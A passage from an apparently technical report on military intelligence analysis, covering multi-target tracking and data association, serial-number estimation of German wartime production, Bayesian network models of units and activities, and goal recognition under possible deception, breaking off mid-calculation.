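Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps several complete histories of which report belonged to which track and uses later reports to decide between them. In the channel example, the program would keep the first pairing at 73 per cent and the second at 27 per cent, each with its own positions for A and B. Suppose that a photograph then shows a ship resembling A further up the channel, and that the photograph is eight times as probable under the second pairing. The odds on the first pairing fall from 2.7 to 1 to about 0.34 to 1, so the second is now 75 per cent likely. A nearest-neighbour program would have kept only the first pairing, so it would go on attaching A's earlier identification to B. A reused track number may have caused a similar mix-up aboard *Vincennes*.

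MHT still has to prune unlikely histories, and a cut-off at 30 per cent would have removed the second pairing just before the photograph arrived. A cap on the number of hypotheses can cause the same loss. Eight unrelated two-way ambiguities in different parts of a map produce 256 combinations, so a program limited to 200 must drop some. Dividing the tracks into groups that have no reports in common, and keeping separate hypotheses for each group, avoids many of these combinations. It doesn't help in a crowded harbour, where all the ambiguities are connected.

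### When the number of entities is unknown

Standard JPDA and MHT assume that the number of real objects is mostly known (Balakrishnan, Barik and colleagues, 2025, *GPU-GLMB*). Designers usually add separate rules for starting and ending tracks, such as starting a track after three consecutive reports. Random finite set filters instead include the uncertain number of objects in the probability calculation. A random finite set is a collection whose members and size can both be uncertain.

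Many of these filters store, for each possible entity, the probability that it exists and an estimate of its position. Suppose a ship has a 90 per cent probability of existing and the sensor detects 90 per cent of the ships in its field of view. If the sensor reports nothing, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a missed ship and 0.1 for no ship, so the probability of existence falls to 47 per cent. A second miss lowers it to 8 per cent. With a sensor that detects only 70 per cent of ships, two misses would leave it at 45 per cent.

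The number of entities can be estimated from the probability that each possible entity exists. If two possible ships exist with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, there is a 54 per cent chance of two ships, a 42 per cent chance of one and a 4 per cent chance of none. Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture (PMBM) filters also estimate how many entities no sensor has yet detected. If a bay contains an average of two undetected boats and a sweep detects 80 per cent of boats, an average of 0.4 will remain undetected, plus any new arrivals.

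Early random finite set filters estimated only how densely entities were spread over the map, and needed an extra step to pick out individuals. Later ones give each entity a lasting label. Balakrishnan and colleagues regard the main labelled filter, GLMB, as a kind of MHT with a more principled way of calculating the hypotheses' probabilities. GLMB therefore needs the same pruning as MHT, because the number of possible assignments multiplies. It also needs accurate rates for detection, false alarms and arrivals, since an error in any of them can add entities to its estimate or remove them.

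The standard versions also assume that each sensor produces at most one report per entity. A program that finds vehicles in camera images may draw two boxes around one truck, and the filter may then count two trucks. Two ships sailing close together can return a single echo, which can lead the filter to miss one of them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army Research Laboratory, built a version that allows several reports per entity. For ten reports and ten tracks, this raises the number of possible assignments to 11¹⁰, about 26 billion. But the match for one report no longer restricts the matches for the others, so a graphics processor can sample them in parallel. With a simulated convoy of 20 vehicles, each producing five reports per step, the program almost always finished an update within the required tenth of a second. Its vehicle count was nearly correct after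 the first few steps. The simulation had no false alarms or missed vehicles, so it was mainly a test of speed.

### How the methods compare

García-Fernández and Xia tested several filters on a simulation in which four objects approach one another, one disappears when they are closest, and the other three separate. Each time step includes about ten false alarms. The error score combines position errors with penalties for missed and false objects, and lower is better. All the filters in the table are random finite set filters, but they treat competing assignments differently. If the number of objects were known and fixed, the ordinary averaging filter would be JPDA.

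| Treatment of assignments | Error at 99% detection | At 90% | At 80% | At 70% | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up to 200 hypotheses | 2.34 | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 | 4.2 |
| Average after relabelling | 2.46 | 2.83 | 3.28 | 3.67 | 1.9 |
| Average | 2.66 | 3.07 | 3.62 | 4.03 | 0.4 |
| Keep only the best | 2.83 | 3.54 | 4.81 | 5.82 | 0.3 |

Keeping only the best assignment gives an error only 21 per cent above that of the best filter at 99 per cent detection, but 59 per cent above it at 70 per cent. Averaging after relabelling almost matches the best filter at the lowest detection rate and takes less than half the time. At 90 per cent detection, the other three filters differed mainly in how quickly they stopped reporting the object that had disappeared. A commander relying on one of the slower filters would have seen that object on the map for longer.

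Neural networks can learn the association step from examples. Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking*, trained a tracker called CNSF, which carries forward a position, an uncertainty and a probability of existence for each object. They compared it with three conventional filters and an earlier learned tracker, Track-MT3, which reprocesses the last 20 sweeps at each update. The easy setting had 5 false alarms per sweep, a 95 per cent detection rate and no measurement noise. The hard setting had 15 false alarms per sweep, an 85 per cent detection rate, noisy measurements and up to 16 objects. The scores are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

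| Tracker | Error, easy | Error, medium | Error, hard | Milliseconds per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHT, up to 8 hypotheses | 0.58 | 1.60 | 2.58 | 89 |
| GLMB, up to 64 hypotheses | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 1,615 |
| PMBM, up to 25 hypotheses | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 (learned) | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.68 | 117 |
| CNSF (learned) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 31 |

CNSF was the most accurate in every setting and also the fastest. Liu and Dai helped the conventional filters by giving them the true detection and false-alarm rates, but put them at a disadvantage by limiting how many hypotheses they could keep. The PMBM filter could keep at most 25, compared with 200 in the test by García-Fernández and Xia, and the poor result for MHT may be due largely to its limit of eight. CNSF was also trained on simulations of the same three settings, so its lead may not carry over to a sensor with a different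 pattern of false alarms.

CNSF's accuracy seems to depend heavily on its matching rules. When Liu and Dai removed the constraint that discourages two tracks from claiming the same report, the average error rose from 0.88 to 1.52, worse than either PMBM or GLMB. They say CNSF's main limitation is that it compresses a long-lasting ambiguity into one average state, which also causes trouble for JPDA. Learned methods can also help at an earlier stage. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), which Australia's defence department funded, describes a neural network that detects vessels among sea echoes and passes the detections to a conventional tracker. This system outperformed the methods it was compared with in every scenario, but the paper leaves closely spaced vessels, the hardest case for association, to future work.

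*A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems on about ten minutes of coastal radar data recorded over the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. One is a version of JPDA that estimates whether each target exists. The other is a hybrid that uses a PMBM filter to track strong echoes and a second tracker to search the raw radar image for weak ones.

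With a high detection threshold, the JPDA version produced no false tracks but never found a 4.7-metre boat or a stationary fishing boat. With a low threshold, it found most vessels but produced many short-lived false tracks. The hybrid established a track on the small boat about two minutes before the low-threshold version did, which gave about 2 km more warning. From the 70th of 250 sweeps onward, the hybrid counted the vessels correctly apart from four brief errors.

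The hybrid's advantage may not come from its association method alone, because it also had access to weak echoes that the threshold had removed from the JPDA version's data. The JPDA version's false-alarm rate was also set to the same value at both thresholds, although the lower threshold let through many more false alarms, so a better-tuned version might have produced fewer false tracks. The scoring was also uncertain, because some real vessels were missing from the position records and tracks of them counted as false.

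### Estimating what nobody has seen

A tracker's estimate of undetected entities depends on knowing how often its sensors miss things. Nobody had such a rate for German factories in the Second World War, but the factories put serial numbers on their products. If a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each tank is equally likely to be captured, the captured numbers contain information about the total. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the standard estimate, where M is the highest number observed and k is how many numbers were observed:

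**estimated total = M + M/k − 1**

Suppose the Allies capture four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The estimated total is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. The factory probably issued numbers higher than 60, so the estimate adds one average gap to the highest captured number. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 fall into four gaps that average 14 each, and 60 + 14 = 74.

A sample of four tanks leaves the total very uncertain. If the analyst first treats every total as equally likely, up to some very high limit, Bayes' rule gives about an even chance that the total is above 74 and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 158. The average of the possible totals, weighted by probability, is 88.5. This is higher than 74 because the total cannot be below 60 but could be far above it. A sensible prior, based for example on the size of the factory, would rule out some of the highest totals.

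*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how, from 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London applied this kind of reasoning. After the war they could compare their results with the records of the German armaments ministry under Albert Speer. The table shows tanks produced per month.

| Month | German records | From serial numbers | From other intelligence |
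|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates were 39 per cent too high, 10 per cent too low and 4 per cent too low. The intelligence estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times the true figures. The comparison slightly favours the statistical method, because the intelligence figures date from August 1942 and the serial-number analysis came later. But the accepted intelligence estimates were still far too high when the first serial-number report on tanks appeared, at about 40,000 German tanks produced in total, while the serial numbers indicated no more than 14,000.

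The analysts could not simply put the highest number into the formula, because German authorities gave each manufacturer blocks of numbers and often left the end of a block unused when a design changed. For the Mark I tank, 37 per cent of the observed numbers fell in the first quarter of a block of 100, and only 18 per cent in the last. The analysts used this imbalance to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped. They checked the result against engine numbers and, later, gearbox numbers, which ran in unbroken series.

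The analysts had only two Panther tanks to examine before D-Day, but each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried its mould number. One manufacturer's highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that the manufacturer had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mould could produce, and from this they estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The figure in the records was 276. The match was this close partly by luck, since the calculation assumed that the factories were working at full capacity, but a second method gave a similar figure.

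### How the sampling assumption fails

The formula assumes that analysts understand the numbering and that every item is equally likely to turn up. Ruggles and Brodie report several cases in which one of these conditions failed without any deliberate deception. Analysts underestimated the production of assault guns by 71 per cent in 1942 and 62 per cent in 1943, largely because collectors of markings neglected these guns in favour of tanks. The first estimate for the V-2 rocket was 670 when the true figure was 1,900, because the Germans used a separate series for test rockets that they never fired at England or Belgium.

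An estimate can also be wrong because it accurately counts the wrong thing. Analysts used the numbers on V-1 flying bomb components to estimate that Germany had produced 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up assembly, and Germany had probably produced no more than 6,000 bombs. The estimate's disagreement with the known launch rate was a warning sign, but the analysts could not explain the discrepancy at the time.

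An opponent who knew about the method could defeat it. After 1940, German tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes for security but left the serial numbers in a usable order. (Krupp's factory at Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped its code on them, which made the code easy to solve.) Random serial numbers would have hidden far more, and skipping large blocks of numbers could have made production look higher than it was.

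The opponent could also leave the serial numbers unchanged and control which tanks the other side sees. Suppose an army has 100 tanks and keeps the newest 40 far from the front. Every captured tank then comes from the first 60, so the estimates will settle around 60, and more captures would narrow the calculated range around that wrong answer. Analysts would need other evidence to detect the problem, such as numbers on spare parts, photographs of depots or the dates on the newest captured tanks.

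## Building a model of units, activities and relations

Tracking and data association produce a list of probable entities, such as twelve vehicles near a crossroads. A commander also wants to know what unit the vehicles form, what it is doing and which larger formation it belongs to. The answers depend on one another, because a unit's type affects what it is likely to be doing, and both affect what sensors pick up. A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies, so that a report about one changes the probabilities of the others.

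### How a network saves effort

In principle, a single table could list the probability of every combination of values. For 20 yes-or-no variables there are 2²⁰ combinations, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, someone would have to supply 1,048,575 numbers. A network needs far fewer because it states which variables each one depends on directly. These are the variable's parents, and the probability of any combination is a product:

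**P(combination) = the product, over every variable, of P(its value | its parents' values)**

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. If no variable has more than three parents, 20 variables need at most 160 numbers.

A designer who leaves out an arrow between two variables assumes that neither directly affects the other. For example, if haze affects two cameras and the network has no haze variable, it will treat their shared mistakes as independent evidence.

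### Four variables by hand

Suppose a unit is either a headquarters or a supply depot, and is either preparing to move or staying put. A listening post reports heavy radio traffic, which is normal for a headquarters but unusual for a depot unless it is preparing to move. An aerial photograph shows crews loading vehicles, and whether they do so depends only on the unit's activity. The model therefore has arrows from type and activity to the radio report, and from activity to the photograph.

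In this invented example, the unit has a prior probability of 0.2 of being a headquarters and, whatever its type, a prior probability of 0.3 of preparing to move. The network needs eight numbers, while a full table needs 15.

| Type and activity | Prior | Chance of heavy traffic | Chance of loading in photograph | After radio report | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, preparing | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14% | 22% |
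| Headquarters, staying | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 29% | 6% |
| Depot, preparing | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 43% | 69% |
| Depot, staying | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% | 3% |

The radio report raises the probability of a headquarters from 20 to 43 per cent. The photograph then lowers it to 28 per cent because it makes preparations to move much more likely, and these would explain the radio traffic even at a depot. Statisticians call this explaining away. Headquarters and depots are equally likely to produce such a photograph, so without the radio report it would have left the probability of a headquarters at 20 per cent. A program that estimated type and activity separately would leave the probability at 43 per cent after the photograph.

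*SPOOK* (Pfeffer, Koller and colleagues, 1999, put online in 2013) shows the same effect in a model of missile battalions. The probability that a certain battery had been hit rose from 0.06 to 0.44 on news that its battalion was under heavy fire. It fell to 0.28 when no report mentioned damaged launchers. Learning that the surroundings offered good concealment raised it to 0.33, because concealment could also explain the lack of damage reports.

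### Why a fixed network fails

The network for the unit in the wood works because there is one unit and the same four variables always apply. Laskey and Mahoney call such a network a template. It suits medical diagnosis but not a military situation, where the number of units and the variables relevant to each vary. A radar's transmission mode is strong evidence of what an air-defence battery is doing, but a unit without a radar has no such variable.

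A single network covering everything would be large, and it would be too rigid because the composition of battalions varies. In the domain that Pfeffer and colleagues modelled, a battalion has about 200 vehicles, launchers and other items, each with four or five variables, so its network would have around a thousand nodes.

A modeller can also build separate networks for batteries and battalions, with the battalion's network containing only summaries such as the number of damaged batteries. Pfeffer and colleagues object that someone must then enter one network's conclusions in the other as evidence, which has no sound basis in probability. Entering a 70 per cent chance of damage as "damaged" discards the 30 per cent chance that the battery is undamaged, and feeding the battalion's revised assessment back into the battery's network counts the original report twice.

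### Reusable fragments

Laskey and Mahoney's solution is to store pieces of networks and assemble them when a question arises. Each piece, or network fragment, contains a few related variables, the arrows between them, and blanks for details such as the unit and the time. A fragment supplies the probabilities for its resident variables. It also uses input variables, whose probabilities come from elsewhere.

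One fragment relates a missile unit's activity to how long it will stay where it is. To use it for unit B654, a program fills in the fragment's blanks with "B654" and the relevant times, and every variable in the fragment then refers to that unit. Two other fragments describe the quality of the unit's location, one in terms of how well it supports the unit's mission and the other in terms of how well it supports the unit's current activity. When the program joins all three, they share a single node for activity.

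Because two fragments affect location quality, the program needs a rule for combining their influences. Laskey and Mahoney use a "noisy minimum", under which a location is roughly as good as its weaker feature. The best-known combination rule is noisy-OR, which applies to yes-or-no effects that any of several causes can produce.

The radio example shows how noisy-OR works. The chance of *no* heavy traffic is 0.9 for a depot staying put, 0.2 for a headquarters staying put and 0.3 for a depot preparing to move. Being a headquarters multiplies the chance of no heavy traffic by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, and preparing to move multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. If the two causes act independently, the chance of no heavy traffic for a headquarters preparing to move is 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.33, or about 0.07. Noisy-OR gives a 93 per cent chance of heavy traffic, close to the 90 per cent in the table,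 without anyone having to estimate that case separately.

The 10 per cent chance of heavy traffic when neither cause is present is the "leak". Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, uses the leak to represent causes that the network leaves out. *Efficient Search-Based Inference for Noisy-OR Belief Networks* (2013) explains that noisy-OR needs one number per cause, while a full table doubles in size with each added cause. With ten causes and a leak, noisy-OR needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

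The saving depends on the causes acting independently, and *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* argues that they seldom do. For example, if a headquarters keeps radio silence before it moves, preparing to move makes heavy radio traffic less likely. Noisy-OR cannot represent this because adding a cause never lowers the probability of the effect. An engineer who expects such exceptions should fill in the full probability table for that variable, even if noisy-OR works for the others.

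### Units that nobody has reported

Fragments also let a program add units that no report mentions. *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* gives the example of a reported surface-to-air missile site. The program may then hypothesise other sites in the same battalion, a command post and something the site is there to defend.

Laskey and colleagues work through a case with platoons and companies. When the program receives a first report, it adds to its model a platoon that could have produced the report and a company for the platoon to belong to. A second report may concern the same platoon, another platoon in the same company, or a platoon in a different company. The program therefore adds a second platoon to the model and treats its existence as uncertain.

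If both reports came from the first platoon, the second platoon's type and activity are undefined. Laskey and colleagues give its variables an extra value, written \*, meaning "not relevant". The same value covers false alarms and a third platoon that a company has lost in combat. When \* becomes very probable for a unit, the unit can become a candidate for deletion. The prior probability of \*, which the system's designer sets, influences how many units the model contains.

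The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of reports. Laskey and colleagues consider five companies with about 80 vehicles, which might produce 90 reports, including false alarms. There are over 2.5 million ways to choose four of those reports as a first platoon. Vehicles in a platoon stay close together, so the program can ignore groups that are too spread out, but a cluster of ten vehicles still allows 210 possible platoons. Fast rules called suggestors pick out promising groups, and the network then evaluates them more carefully.

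The commander may not need to know which truck belongs to which platoon if the program gets the number, type, approximate position and activity of the companies right. Laskey and colleagues therefore propose keeping a few groupings that represent the rest. The simpler version they had built considered only the suggestor's candidate and \* for each uncertain association, so if a platoon could plausibly belong to either of two companies, it dropped one of the companies at the start.

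### From a question to a network

The earlier artillery example from *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* shows how a program selects the fragments it needs. The analyst has a report that unit A, the battalion, was moving at time t1, and an intercepted message suggesting that unit B, an artillery battery, is stationary. The analyst asks the program to assume that B belongs to A. It is raining hard, location Y is flat with cover, and location Z is flat and open. The analyst wants to know how well Y and Z would suit B, and whether A will still be moving at a later time, t2.

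The program builds the network in five steps:

1. It fixes the context, which here means the weather and each unit's type and size. These determine which fragments apply, since a location that suits an artillery battery may not suit another kind of unit.
2. It finds the fragment for each report and each question, fills in the blanks, and looks up a stored diagram of everything that influences the variable. It uses the location-suitability fragment twice, once for Y and once for Z.
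3. It joins the diagrams wherever they contain the same variable for the same unit, place and time. A's activity at t1 therefore appears once, and it links the report that A was moving to the question about t2.
4. It removes variables that cannot change the answer or whose effect it can calculate in advance. In this example, all the variables for the units' missions and for the types of unit they support drop out.
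5. It retrieves the probability tables for what remains. The full table for activity has six parents, but a smaller version with three already averages over the variables removed in step 4.

The result is a situation-specific network, the smallest network needed to answer the question. The example gives no probabilities for Y, Z or A's later movement, so it shows how the method works but not whether its answers are good.

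The unit in the wood can illustrate the three kinds of node that a program can drop without changing the answer. A barren node is one that nobody has observed or asked about and that leads to nothing anyone has. If no aircraft has photographed the wood, the photograph's node is barren. (If an aircraft took a photograph that showed no loading, that is evidence, and the node has to stay.)

A node is d-separated from the question when what is already known blocks its influence on the answer. If a patrol has established for certain that the unit is preparing to move, the photograph adds nothing about whether the unit is a headquarters, so the photograph's node can be removed.

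A nuisance node affects the answer, but always in the same way, whatever the reports turn out to be. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the unit's mission is to advance and a 75 per cent chance that it is to defend, and that it would be preparing to move with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If no report bears on the mission and nobody asks about it, the program can replace it with the average:

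0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30

This is the prior for preparing to move in the worked example. If a captured order later reveals the mission, the program has to restore the node.

### When the fragments define a single answer

Fragments written by different people might contradict one another or leave gaps. *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* gives four conditions which together guarantee that a collection of fragments defines exactly one probability distribution in each context:

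1. Every variable, apart from those that set the context, is resident in at least one fragment.
2. If a variable is resident in several fragments, a valid rule exists for combining them.
3. Whatever identifies a variable, such as its unit, place or time, also identifies every variable that depends directly on it.
4. The arrows never form a loop.

The third condition ensures that the program can fill in every blank as it works back from a report to its causes. It fails if a platoon's activity depends on its company's activity and that company is unknown. The program then has to choose among known companies or create a new one, so the guarantee covers unreported units only with the extra mechanisms described above.

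The fourth condition rules out a model in which two units each decide whether to move based on what the other is doing at that moment. A designer can usually avoid this loop by making each unit's activity depend on what the other was doing a little earlier.

Park and Laskey (2018), in *Human-aided Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Learning from Relational Data*, list the conditions for a later version of the method. This version gives each variable a single home fragment, requires every chain of causes to be finite, and allows a variable to be defined in terms of its own earlier values.

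These conditions guarantee that a model is consistent, but its answers can still be wrong. Park and Laskey illustrate their notation with a rule for the probability that the threat level in a region is high. The probability is 1 − 1/n if the region contains n tracked vehicles, such as tanks, and 0 if it contains none. Two tanks give 0.5 and ten give 0.9, but a single tank gives 0, the same as an empty region. Checking the model for loops or missing tables would not catch this mistake.

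### Relational models and component libraries

Probabilistic relational models start from kinds of entity instead of fragments. A designer describes a class such as "battery" once, giving its attributes, its relations to other classes and the probabilities connecting them. Each particular battery inherits that description.

In a 2005 paper, Howard and Stumptner extend these models for military situations. Their version can represent uncertainty about how many batteries a battalion has, which of several places it occupies, and whether a relation between two units exists. It cannot represent uncertainty about identity, because Howard and Stumptner assume that every record refers to a different object. If two radar intercepts might come from the same battery, the model would still have to treat them as coming from two. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail in military use, but leave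 the problem to future work and avoid it by demonstrating their method on the promotion prospects of university lecturers.

SPOOK, which Pfeffer and colleagues built, is also a relational model. They compare fragments to text that a program pastes into a document, because the assembled network doesn't record which nodes form a battery. SPOOK keeps each battery as a separate object and passes on only the information that the rest of the model needs. If several batteries have identical descriptions and no individual evidence, it calculates the result once and reuses it.

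SPOOK also saves effort by using counts, such as the number of working launchers in a battalion. The battalion's next action may depend on how many launchers work, but not on which ones. With 50 launchers, the count has only 51 possible values, whereas a table with a yes-or-no parent for each launcher would need about a quadrillion rows.

Pfeffer and colleagues measured how long SPOOK and an ordinary network took to answer questions about one battalion. With four items of equipment in each group, the ordinary network took 1,292 seconds. SPOOK took 46 seconds without reusing results and 9 seconds when it reused them. The time depends heavily on how many variables the program must consider together. The largest such set had 18 variables in the ordinary network and 8 in SPOOK. If every variable had only two values, those sets would have 262,144 and 256 combinations. Part of the gap in time arose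 because the standard software ordered its calculations poorly, so better software for the ordinary network would have narrowed it.

The software described in *Situation assessment via Bayesian belief networks* (Das, Grey and Gonsalves, 2002) assembles a network from a library of smaller ones to answer a particular intelligence question, and can spread the parts across several computers. *Distributed Belief Propagation for Situation Assessment in Net-Centric Environment* (Das, 2015) presents a later design in which two local centres assess enemy probing in their own areas and send the results to a third, which estimates the overall threat of attack. This suits the way military headquarters divide their work, but if both local centres rely on the same informant, the third must account for that to avoid counting the informant twice.

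Most of the published evidence for these systems comes from demonstrations. *Multi-entity Bayesian networks for situation assessment* (Wright, Mahoney and colleagues, 2002) describes prototypes that inferred larger formations from vehicle tracks, but demonstrations like these do not establish an error rate. In *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, a paper from the 1990s, Mahoney and Laskey (2013) describe how experts checked their models by reviewing the definitions and probabilities, looking at which variables had the most influence, and judging the models' answers to invented cases. These checks can find mistakes, but they compare a model with the opinions of experts, some of whom may have helped to build it. Mahoney and Laskey wrote that testing whether the system met its operational purpose was "not yet feasible".

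| Work | What the developers presented | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laskey and colleagues | Platoons and companies inferred from vehicle reports | Worked example, partly implemented |
| Mahoney and Laskey | Models of missile units | Review by experts |
| Wright and colleagues | Prototypes that inferred formations from tracks | Demonstration |
| Das and colleagues | A network library applied to a battlefield scenario | Demonstration |
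| Howard and Stumptner | Promotion of lecturers | Worked example |
| Pfeffer and colleagues | Time to answer questions about a simulated battalion | Measured speed |

SPOOK's speed is the only measured performance in the table. It is good evidence that a program can handle a network of several thousand nodes, but it doesn't show how often the answers would be right.

### The cost of the tables

Someone has to supply the probabilities. Mahoney and Laskey's models had about 50 variables for each type of unit. If each variable had two possible values and three parents, an expert would need to give 400 probabilities per type. With four possible values per variable, the expert would need to give 9,600.

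Mahoney and Laskey saved work by modelling two kinds of missile unit in depth and then adapting the structure for others. They also ranked variables by their effect on a given answer, which helps experts decide where precision matters. When the question was how long a Scud missile battery would stay in place, the battery's current activity mattered most and the reported number of launchers hardly mattered.

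Medical modellers again have an advantage over military ones, who have often had to begin by interviewing experts. Pradhan and Provan (2013) describe in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* how they built one of the largest networks of the 1990s, drawing on a medical knowledge base that had already taken two years to develop. Carr (2008) found in *Investigating the applicability of Bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence* that conditional probabilities were the least troublesome way to ask experts for their judgements. Some networks accept a range instead of a single probability.

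Learning the tables from data would avoid many of these interviews. Park and Laskey propose combining data with expert knowledge because building models by hand is slow. But *Mixture Modeling based Probabilistic Situation Awareness* (2015) points out that suitable training data are seldom available. Exercises can supply some data, but mostly about how one's own forces behave.

Language models are a newer possible source of a network's structure and probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tests them in place of experts for estimating the probabilities, but takes the arrows as given. *ANCHOR* (2026) has a language model propose the structure as well, and reports better-calibrated probabilities and fewer answers of "unknown". It also warns that biases and invented structure can pass into the finished network,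 and that some answers that would have been "unknown" may instead be confident mistakes. A language model could reasonably draft probability tables for an expert to correct, but it is less likely to be useful for an opponent's unpublished habits, which are often what the analyst most needs to know.

The tables also need upkeep. When an opponent reorganises its battalions, a designer who copied the battalion model into many networks must find and change every copy. With classes, a single change to the class applies to every unit that inherits from it. If some units still follow the old pattern, the designer may need separate classes during the transition.

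Stored shortcuts can also go out of date. The prior of 0.30 for preparing to move assumed a 25 per cent chance that the unit's mission was to advance. If the opponent goes on the offensive and that chance rises to 60 per cent, the prior should be 0.44, but the program will keep using 0.30 until someone recalculates it. *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* reports that arrows change little once experts have settled them, but that stored tables take a relatively large amount of work to maintain where the knowledge base changes regularly.

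Mahoney and Laskey recommend recording the reasons for the numbers as well as the numbers. Two rows of a table may be equal because the experts think a factor makes no difference, or only by coincidence. Someone who later revises one row needs to know which, because in the first case the other row has to change too.

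## Inferring intentions when the opponent may deceive

A network can show that a unit is probably preparing to move without showing where it will go or why. To estimate its destination and purpose, an analyst can reason backwards from actions to goals, a method known as plan recognition. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare it to planning in reverse. A recogniser starts with some of the actions and looks for the goal that best explains them, whereas planning software starts with a goal and looks for the most efficient way to reach it.

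Many earlier recognisers matched actions against a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner's program works out plans as it needs them, so it does not depend on an expert having listed the right one. It scores each goal by how well it predicts the observed actions:

**P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ C**

C is the total of the products for all the goals. To get the likelihood, the program finds the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the extra cost of including them, then:

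**P(actions | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ))**

The number β measures how strongly the observer expects people to avoid unnecessary cost. If β is close to 0, every goal has a likelihood of about one half and the observer learns almost nothing from the actions.

Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* defines Δ more simply for journeys, as the length of the shortest route through the places where the traveller was seen minus the length of the shortest route overall. Suppose a ship leaves port for one of three harbours, all equally likely beforehand, and a patrol aircraft sees it 40 km out. The distances are invented, and β is 0.1 per kilometre.

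| Harbour | Direct route | Route through the sighting | Extra distance | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km | 100 km | 0 km | 0.50 | 61% |
| B | 100 km | 110 km | 10 km | 0.27 | 33% |
| C | 80 km | 110 km | 30 km | 0.05 | 6% |

With β at 0.02, the posteriors would be 38, 35 and 27 per cent. The analyst therefore needs some evidence of how directly such ships usually sail.

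Masters and Sardina also proved that the ranking of the goals depends only on where the traveller started and is now. An airport security team could therefore work out in advance where a passenger would have to be for a particular gate to become the most likely destination. But the ranking doesn't reflect anything the traveller did on the way. A ship that first steamed towards C and then turned back to its current position would produce the same ranking as one that had gone there directly.

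The formula also does not account for the number of good routes to each goal. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, it assigns equal probability to a goal with two shortest routes and a goal with 3,003. A traveller heading for the second goal could have taken many other routes, so the sighting should make the first goal more probable.

### How much of a plan an observer needs to see

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of simulated problem, with 15 problems for each row of results. The table shows how often the true goal was among those the program ranked most likely, and how many goals, on average, tied for the top rank.

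| What the observer had to infer | Possible goals | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Goals sharing top rank | Correct with 50% seen | Goals sharing top rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word someone is spelling with blocks | 20 | 100% | 6.0 | 100% | 2.2 |
| Where someone is taking keys | 7.5 | 75% | 1.4 | 100% | 1.0 |
| What a hacker is after | 15 | 100% | 1.8 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Where packages are going | 10 | 90% | 2.3 | 100% | 1.2 |
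| What a student is doing | 2 | 93% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Which meal a cook is preparing | 3 | 88% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.3 |

These figures are good, but the 100 per cent for the spelling problem at 10 per cent observed means only that the program had narrowed 20 words to about six that included the right one. The figures also come from a planner that always finds an optimal plan, which took about 20 minutes for each of those spelling problems. A faster planner took under a minute, but at 10 per cent observed it never had the right word among its top-ranked words.

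The test also favoured the method, because in four of the six problems the actions came from optimal plans, which the formula assumes people follow. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) examines a related weakness in such tests. On an older dataset, one recogniser classified 85 per cent of possible goals correctly when 10 per cent of the actions were visible, and 95 per cent when half were visible. On a new dataset built from several plans for each goal, its accuracy fell when half or less of the plan was visible.

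Newer methods are better at inferring goals from very little evidence. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) reports results on a standard benchmark whose plans average 9.6 actions. After 10 per cent of the plan, or about one action, the new method's top three goals included the true one 65 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for an older method. After 20 per cent of the plan, the figures were 90 and 65 per cent, and from 30 per cent onwards both methods reached 100 per cent.

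### When an opponent can stage the evidence

The simulated cooks and travellers in these tests were not trying to mislead anyone, but a military opponent may choose actions partly to influence what an observer concludes. The likelihood of a sign then depends on both what the opponent intends to do and what the opponent wants the observer to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain sign appears 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Its likelihood ratio is 9, so it raises a prior of 20 per cent to 69 per cent. Now suppose that an opponent who has no plan to attack stages the sign half the time, and that the staging succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The probability of the sign without an attack becomes:

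0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

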